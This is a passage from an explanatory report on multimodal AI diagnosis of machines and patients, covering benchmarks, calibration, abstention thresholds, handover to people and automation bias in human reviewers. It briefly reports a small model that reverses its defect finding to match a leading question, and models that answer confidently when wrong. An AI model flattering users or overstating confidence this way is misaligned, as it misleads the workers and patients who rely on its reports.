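MMAD's questions are multiple-choice, but factory workers usually ask questions in their own words. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with 410 images, 7,380 open-ended questions and 4,510 multiple-choice ones. On multiple-choice questions about defects in a single image, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 74%. These questions also cover a defect's position and effects, so the scores are not comparable with those for MMAD's first task.

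Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano both did worse on objects that require technical knowledge, such as cables, transistors and circuit boards. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% on ordinary objects and 76% on technical ones. Blurring or darkening the images lowered its overall score on the single-image defect questions by less than one point, and GPT-5 Nano's by almost five. Open-ended answers were weaker. GPT-5 graded them from 1 to 5, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.7 on defects in technical objects, below the pass mark of 3.

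The wording of a question could reverse the answer. One small model reported exposed, frayed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had any defects. When asked to confirm that there were no major defects, the same model reported none and described the insulation as intact. This single example doesn't show how often such reversals happen, but a worker hoping to finish a shift could easily phrase the question the second way.

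Recognising the defect is also the main difficulty in inspecting electrical equipment. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) tested agents on recognising defects and then grading them. The agents graded between 32% and 43% of all cases correctly, but about 91% of the cases in which they had recognised the defect. Most of the AI errors that dermatologists reviewed on skin photographs also came from failing to recognise what the photograph showed.

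### Aircraft engines and fuselages

A borescope is a thin camera probe that lets inspectors see inside an aircraft engine without taking it apart. *Superpixel perception graph neural network for intelligent defect detection of aero-engine blade* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which several experienced inspectors examine the engine with a borescope and a maintenance manual. It also reports that one earlier AI method could identify the type of defect but could not locate or measure it, and another could only flag an image as abnormal.

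Missed-defect and false-alarm rates for AI on borescope images from working engines are hard to find. The nearest figures come from photographs of the outside of aircraft. *Aircraft Fuselage Defect Detection using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early study, reports that a system missed 3.5% of the small image patches that contained a defect and raised a false alarm on about 4% of sound patches. The system found at least part of every defect.

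That result comes from only 12 test images, and a fuselage in good light is easier to inspect than a dark engine full of curved, reflective blades. Even a low error rate can make false alarms likely when software inspects many blades. If software had a false-alarm rate of 4% per blade and inspected 80 sound blades, it would raise about three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.96⁸⁰, or 96%. An inspector can recheck the flagged blades, but has no reason to recheck a cracked one that the software has passed.

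## Stated confidence and handing a case to a person

An inspector might still check a cracked engine blade that software passed as sound if the software also reported low confidence. Most multimodal models will state a confidence, such as 80%, when asked. If the number is reliable, an agent can diagnose the cases it will probably get right and abstain on the others, which means declining to diagnose them and passing them to a person or a further test.

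### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The table groups 200 hypothetical diagnoses from a car-repair assistant.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 |
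| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 |

This assistant is overconfident in every group, so its users would check too little. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that an underconfident assistant instead sends people cases it could have handled.

Expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − stated confidence|

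Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 11.5 percentage points.

To be useful, stated confidence needs a low calibration error and also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The assistant got 144 of the 200 diagnoses right, so if it had stated 72% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told which diagnoses to check. A company with enough confirmed repairs could fix the calibration by displaying 80% whenever the assistant reports 95%, but relabelling cannot fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

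### The threshold for answering

How confident an agent should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right, G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one, and count abstaining as zero. On average, answering is worth:

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive, and answering is better than abstaining, when:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (G = 1, L = 9), the agent should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Suggesting the wrong fuse to a driver might waste only a few minutes, so the threshold could be near 50%. The danger of telling a patient that a melanoma is harmless could justify a threshold above 99%.

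The rule fails if the stated confidence is wrong. With a 90% threshold, the invented assistant would give all 100 of the answers it rated at 95% confidence. The 80 right answers would gain 80 points and the 20 wrong ones would lose 180, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on all 100.

### RadLE and RadLE 2.0

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Ashoka University in India, did not measure confidence at first. The September 2025 version used 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. The prompt forbade any statement of uncertainty, so a guess looked the same as a firm diagnosis.

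Accuracy then rose quickly. Datta and colleagues' update of 20 November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reports that the model scored 51% on the same 50 cases through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases. Models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

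Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on handover, an index that combines how reliable a model's answers are, what share of cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

Three hypothetical models show how this can happen. Each either answers with full confidence or replies "I don't know", and each case is worth 10 points (2,000 ÷ 200).

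| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points | Points if errors cost nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 | −7,000 |
| B | 95 | 25 | 80 | 48% | 700 | −1,300 |
| C | 57 | 3 | 140 | 29% | 540 | 300 |

Model A gives the most correct answers, but its errors cancel most of its points. Model B gives 15 fewer correct answers than Model A but 65 fewer wrong ones, and it scores highest. Model C has the highest share of correct answers among the cases it answers, at 95%, but it leaves 140 cases to people, so its handover score would depend on how much weight the index gives to coverage.

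RadLE 2.0 weights gains and losses equally, so a full-confidence guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In a hospital, the harm from a wrong diagnosis usually outweighs the benefit of a correct one. The last column weights errors nine times as heavily as correct answers, and under that weighting only Model C is worth using.

According to The Decoder, several of the real models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The laboratory plans to add new models and has announced a full paper.

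### Asking the model for a number

The easiest way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer*, tested this in November with eight open-weight models and 3,888 single MRI slices from healthy volunteers and patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each model answered whether a slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and stated its confidence. The researchers then tried every possible confidence threshold, accepting the answers above it and referring the rest to a clinician.

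On the glioma patients' slices, no threshold brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% for any model. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. These results overstate the models' performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right.

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumour, its average confidence was 90.5% for both correct and incorrect answers. Its confidence therefore depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct.

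Such a number can appear to work in one group of patients and fail in another. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence and correctness, a measure of how far the two rise together, into parts. The part that comes from the choice of answer is:

q(1 − q) × (c_yes − c_no) × (r_yes − r_no)

*q* is the share of "yes, tumour" answers, *c* is the average confidence in each answer and *r* is the share of each answer that is right. On the glioma patients' slices, 70% of which were abnormal, "yes" was right more often than "no". Gemma-4-12B was also more confident when it answered "yes", so the result is positive. In healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the last bracket is −1 and the result is negative. In that group, Gemma-4-12B's correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82.

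A hospital that tested models only on healthy people could choose a very poor one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% error limit on healthy volunteers without referring any slices to a person, but it detected only 4% of the abnormal slices from patients.

The study did not include the leading commercial models, and it used single slices, which contain less information than whole scans. Its reference labels also counted some effects of treatment as abnormal. There is less evidence on live consultations, although *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) reports that existing models are poorly calibrated on video and sound too.

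Training can make a model's confidence better calibrated. Tang and Chen trained one version of a model to assign a probability to each answer on a list, and another to write its answer as text. By one measure, the first version's calibration error was 9 to 126 times lower in three of four types of task, with similar accuracy. However, the test sets had at most 200 images per task, and the first version also received more detailed training signals. The method needs a complete list of possible answers, which is easier to write for a chest X-ray than for a car that won't start.

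The best result on machines comes from a narrow system, Chen and colleagues' bearing-fault detector. It nearly always assigned higher confidence to a right diagnosis than to a wrong one. There seems to be no comparable test of whether a repair chatbot's stated confidence predicts successful repairs.

### Repeating the question

If an assistant is asked the same question several times and blames the battery, then the starter motor, then a fuse, it is probably guessing. But repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

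In the first RadLE test, GPT-5 and o3 received similar marks across three runs, despite accuracies of only 30% and 23%. Stable marks therefore do not guarantee accuracy. Datta and colleagues' comparison of marks does not show how often the models repeated the same error, because two different wrong diagnoses would both have scored zero.

*EVADE* (2026) describes a system in which a model answers from the whole image, then zooms in on a region it has selected and answers again. Depending on how well the two answers agree, the system accepts the answer, tries to reconcile them or abstains. An agent with a live camera could also ask for a new photograph from another angle.

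### Comparing with retrieved cases

A system can also search a library of labelled pictures for similar ones and check whether their labels support its answer. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (2026), Hariharan, Xu and Yan did this with about 130,000 photographs of everyday subjects. Their system accepts an answer if the nearest matches are close and mostly agree, answers with a caution if they give weaker support, and abstains if they are poor or contradictory.

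On 5,000 test pictures, the system kept 89% of its answers, and the accuracy of those it kept rose from 85.8% to 88.9%. These percentages imply that it withheld about 548 answers, of which about 213 were wrong, compared with about 78 if it had withheld the same number at random. The other 335 were right, so most of the cases it would have sent to a person did not need to be sent.

The method depends on the library, which may have no close match for a rare disease or an unusual engine. When conditions look alike, the nearest pictures may show the wrong one. *DoubleTake* (2026) addresses this by retrieving contrasting medical images and comparing the new picture with each.

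### Separating weak images from weak reasoning

Users cannot tell from a single confidence figure what to do next. A driver can retake a blurred photograph, but a better photograph will not help if the model misdiagnosed a part that was already clearly visible.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) asks a model for one confidence in what it saw, *v*, and another in its reasoning, *r*, and combines them as:

overall confidence = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

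If a model is 30% sure of what the photograph shows and 90% sure of its reasoning, the formula gives 45%, while an ordinary average would give 60%. This keeps high confidence in the reasoning from hiding doubt about the image. But the model must still report that doubt accurately. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence depended little on the model's own description of the image, even after calibration training.

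Testers can instead change the input and record whether the answer changes. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) blurred, cropped and darkened each image and added noise to it, then replaced it with a blank one. They also asked the model to recheck its answer against the image. For questions about position, they reversed the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of". The visual evidence may be weak if blurring changes the answer. If the answer stays the same when "left" becomes "right", the model has probably confused the positions.

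These checks helped to identify the type of error. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, the score for identifying it rose from 0.71 with confidence alone to 0.82 with the checks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Prakash and colleagues tried three formulas for combining the checks into a single score, and these could worsen decisions about when to abstain. The checks also require six or seven extra runs per answer, which would slow a live call.

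Knowing the type of error helped to correct it. When the model Qwen3-VL answered questions about the positions of objects, a general instruction to reason again cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2%. Choosing an instruction to suit the suspected error left accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.6%.

### Getting a model to abstain

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models almost never abstained under standard prompts, even on questions that had no answer. Stronger instructions and a separate checking agent increased abstention but also led to fewer correct answers. No system scored above 65% on both answering the answerable questions and abstaining from the others.

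Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that, for written medical questions, adding a clear option to abstain increased safe abstention more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the order of its task. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested the medical model MedGemma-4B on 200 photographs with the skin lesion covered. The model abstained in 12% of cases when asked directly for a diagnosis, and in 72% when it had to describe the image first. A clinic would also need to know how often the second prompt made the model abstain on clear photographs of lesions.

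### The cost of handing over too often

An agent could avoid every wrong diagnosis by referring everyone, but patients would wait longer and reviewers would have less time for the people who need them. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) measures this drawback. In October the company, which builds clinical software, gave 20 models written summaries of 900 synthetic patients and asked them to decide which patients needed more than routine care.

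The five highest-scoring models missed about 2% of serious cases and escalated 27% to 29% of harmless ones. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of serious cases and escalated 28% of harmless ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed almost the same share of serious cases, 2.0%, but escalated 40% of harmless ones. Newer models can therefore reduce needless referrals without missing more disease.

If a clinic used Claude Opus 5.5 for 1,000 patients, 50 of them seriously ill, the model would escalate 49 of the 50 at the rates in the test, along with about 263 patients who needed only routine care. Results in a real clinic could be quite different, because the models in the test received no photographs, examination results or vital signs and could not ask questions. Some of the ranked models were also among the AI reviewers that wrote the reference used to check the scoring rules.

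Cortico Health Technologies weights a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a needless escalation. Under the threshold rule, an agent should choose routine care only if the chance that the patient is fine exceeds 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%. The company describes the ratio as provisional, and a clinic with long waiting lists might choose a lower one.

The simple rule also counts every handover as zero, although the person who receives the case can be wrong too. Tang and Chen cite earlier research that found handing over moves errors instead of removing them. If the person is right with probability *h* and the handover itself costs H, the agent should answer when:

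p > h − H ÷ (G + L)

With G = 1, L = 9, a handover cost of 0.5 and a specialist who is right 83% of the time, the threshold is 0.83 − 0.05, or 78%. Under the simple rule, it was 90%. The 83% should be the specialist's accuracy on the cases the agent hands over, which may be harder than average for the specialist too. A less expert reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion more readily, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

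An agent can often ask for more information instead of guessing or handing the case to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking for more information about the patient as a separate option from passing the case to a clinician. For a car that will not start, the agent could ask for a voltmeter reading before it sends the driver to a garage.

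## People who check the agent's answer

Handing a case to a person, or having a person approve every diagnosis, helps only if that person can detect the agent's mistakes. To do so, the reviewer needs the original image, time to study it, the skill to recognise the fault and an opinion that the agent's answer has not influenced. For example, a doctor who supervises video consultations from written summaries does not see the original image. A driver can look at the car but may not know what a healthy drive belt looks like.

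### How many faults two checks miss

Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults and an independent reviewer misses 20%. If the reviewer examines every machine that the agent passes, the share of faults that both miss is:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

Now suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of the agent's all-clears without looking. The faults among them go straight through, and the reviewer still misses a fifth of the others:

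0.10 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.084, or 8.4%

Out of 1,000 faulty machines, the agent alone would miss 100. A careful reviewer would reduce that to 20, and a hurried one to 84. Even with the hurried reviewer, the company could truthfully say that a person approves every result.

The 2% also assumes that the faults the agent misses are no harder than others for the reviewer to spot. But a hairline crack in a dark photograph is hard for anyone to see. If the reviewer missed half of the faults that the agent had missed, the two together would miss 5% of all faults, even if the reviewer examined every machine. A reviewer can also add errors by dismissing correct alarms. Dismissing 5% of them would add 4.5 percentage points (0.90 × 0.05), more than twice the original 2%.

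Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, makes the reviewer even less independent. Researchers usually measure it by showing people wrong answers and recording how often they accept them.

### Wrong suggestions in image reading

In one such experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

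| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to hospitals, because no real AI product was involved. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a real tool with that error rate would be a poor one.

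A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 found a smaller but still large effect. Its 60 mammograms included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at those images, so the AI's all-clear seems to have affected how they searched as well as what they decided. If an agent missed 10% of cancers, this drop in sensitivity would raise the share missed by both the agent and the radiologist from 2.9% to 6.1%.

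False alarms can mislead reviewers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked spots as certainly clear without the software, but only 23% with it. The three most experienced readers rated 63% that way in both conditions. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

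However, the same software raised the least experienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. The most easily misled readers also benefited most, so they would miss more cases without it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar trade-off in radiography. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Based on the overall figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2), so a hospital that tracked only the average could easily overlook the harm from incorrect feedback.

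Harm is rarer when the AI is seldom wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI gave pathologists a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

### Time pressure and partial influence

A reviewer can also move part of the way towards a wrong answer. When the answer is a number, researchers measure this as the weight of advice:

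weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates that 30% of the cells in a picture are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave 28 pathology experts 20 such pictures, first without an AI and again at least two weeks later with one. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice from the AI led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts still performed better with the AI.

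A reviewer can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a test in which trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates alongside breast images. When they had categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Comparing the reviewer's reading with the AI's would not reveal this error, because the reading was right.

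### Physicians using language models

Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of language models does not stop wrong AI recommendations from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

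Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written questions about skin disease, then saw an answer, with citations, from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

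The physicians also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize which answers seemed supported. Physicians already persuaded by a wrong answer may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. A box drawn around a supposed crack might persuade a mechanic in the same way, although the experiment used only text.

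Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The light would be less useful when the other models make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could increase trust in it.

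People show some of this deference to human advice too. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

These experiments tested people in medicine, so their percentages do not show how often factory or garage staff would accept a wrong answer. Automation bias could well appear there too, since researchers first described it in aviation. A mechanic can often guard against it by measuring a voltage or removing a part, whereas an inspector approving a stream of photographs works more like a radiologist. Evidence on live video is lacking even in medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that no comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong suggestions during a scan.

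### A physician watching every conversation

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a text version of AMIE on real patients under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

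A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen and had to step in if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if AMIE caused significant distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No conversation met these criteria. The physicians did speak to three patients about the content of their conversations, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

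The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is encouraging but does not show that dangerous conversations are very rare. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The result also depends on the supervisors recognising harm.

The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards were a less dependable check. They were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review them. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this partly to the time staff needed to store and email the transcripts and expect a system built into the clinic's records to do better.

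Having a physician watch every conversation is also expensive. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot support numerical claims about the benefit over ordinary care, according to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that Google plans to address this with a randomised study of patients across the United States.

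### Reviewing AMIE's notes afterwards

A physician can save time by reviewing a case after the conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that questions the patient but leaves individual medical advice to a physician. g-AMIE drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. The physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

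In 60 simulated text consultations, this review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Few edits helped partly because g-AMIE's first diagnosis was usually already correct (in 81.7% of scenarios, according to an automatic grader). Even so, the independent physicians who evaluated the cases approved of the reviewers' final decision only half the time.

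A reviewer can use the transcript to check what the patient said, but it contains no answers to questions g-AMIE didn't ask. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than the human clinicians did on the same task. To find out about the other symptoms, the reviewer would have to notice that they were missing and contact the patient.

### Patients and drivers as checkers

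Someone using a chatbot at home is often the only person checking its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or any other method they liked. Participants read a medical scenario and had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

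When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group, who mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

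Much of the loss happened during the conversation. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete.

Users then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, withholding a symptom and later using it to test the model's suggestions.

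The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants read about invented patients, and none of them sent a photograph. A picture might supply a detail that the user forgot to mention, but it would not show the user how to judge the answer.

Car owners and home repairers face the same difficulty. Sean Hollister could ask an expert to check FixBot's claim about the solder joint, but most people don't know one. They can still ask the assistant for a test that would confirm the diagnosis before they buy a part.

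### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. After AI was introduced, their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have growths. If doctors found growths in 80% of the patients who had them in both periods, a fall in the share of patients with growths from 35.5% to 28% would by itself lower the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Workload or the choice of which patients to examine without AI could also have changed. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without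 AI for several months, then compare their unaided performance on similar patients.

This possibility matters for any plan that relies on people to catch the AI's errors. If a reviewer's own miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, the joint miss rate in the opening example would rise from 2% to 3%, even if the reviewer examined every case. Regular practice without the AI might help preserve reviewers' skill, though the Polish study did not test this.

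### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to record it before showing the AI's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%.

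The trial did not deliberately include errors, so it provides little evidence about which order protects better against wrong advice. Answering first does not fully protect against it, because the physicians who abandoned right answers in the CORA experiment had already recorded them. But a recorded first answer makes the disagreement visible, so a third person can settle it.

The reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. When the physician answered first, the AI was given that answer, although it was supposed to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore not show either one the other's answer until both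 have finished.

### A second independent reading

Some breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and an AI can replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on a design in which the AI read first and a radiologist second. The radiologists were better at correcting a wrong first reading from the AI than one from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision, so automation bias is not inevitable.

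The final decisions were nevertheless less accurate with the AI (80.8%) than with two human readers (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. A different threshold might have reduced them. The same paper describes an earlier trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This change halved the number of independent human readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed arbitration to settle a disagreement.

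### Reviewing only selected cases

Hospitals can save more time by having people review only the cases that the AI flags as doubtful or abnormal. A study of German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, suggests that radiologists already give the other cases less attention. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Normal images may be quicker to read, so the difference does not prove carelessness.

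The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI, with 15% fewer recalls for further tests. Because radiologists did read them, the calculation does not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the remaining cases.

When radiologists review only the mammograms that an AI selects, they can't catch a cancer that it rules out. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates how many more cancers would be missed if an AI removed 85,220 mammograms from human review. These mammograms included 223 cancers. Radiologists had already missed 82 of them in ordinary care, so the AI would have caused 141 additional missed cancers, or about 1.7 per 1,000 mammograms removed. The AI also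 kept for review 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If radiologists found half of these on a more careful reading, the net increase in missed cancers would fall to 108.

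## Tests, follow-up and incident reports that reveal errors

If an AI wrongly clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads, the mistake may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump. A machine that an agent wrongly passes may break down. Evidence from the body or the machine itself can reveal errors that both the agent and a human reviewer make. This evidence is most useful before anyone acts on the diagnosis, and confirmatory tests are meant to provide it then.

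### How one measurement separates two causes

Suppose a car makes no sound when the driver turns the key, and an assistant estimates a 70% chance that the battery has failed and a 30% chance that the starter motor has failed. The driver measures the battery's voltage. Assume that 95% of failed batteries and 5% of good ones read below 12 volts.

As with a patient's symptoms, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the reading's likelihood ratio. A low reading gives 70/30 × 0.95/0.05, or about 44 to 1, which raises the chance of a failed battery from 70% to 98%. A normal reading gives 70/30 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.12 to 1, which lowers the chance to 11%, so the driver should then suspect the starter motor.

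A second photograph of a clean-looking battery would barely change the odds. The output voltage alone could not have shown whether the Honda Civic had a failed ignition switch or a blown fuse.

Real tests are often less decisive. Some failed batteries show a normal voltage at rest, but the voltage drops sharply when the starter draws current. If 30% of failed batteries did this, the chance of a failed battery would still be 42% after a normal reading at rest, and the driver would need to measure again while someone turned the key.

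### Evidence that arrives afterwards

Once someone has acted on the diagnosis, other evidence becomes available.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A removed part | Whether that part is faulty | Another fault may have damaged it |
| A successful repair | That the symptom has gone | The repair may have cured a different fault by accident |
| A biopsy | What the sampled tissue is | The sample may miss the diseased area |
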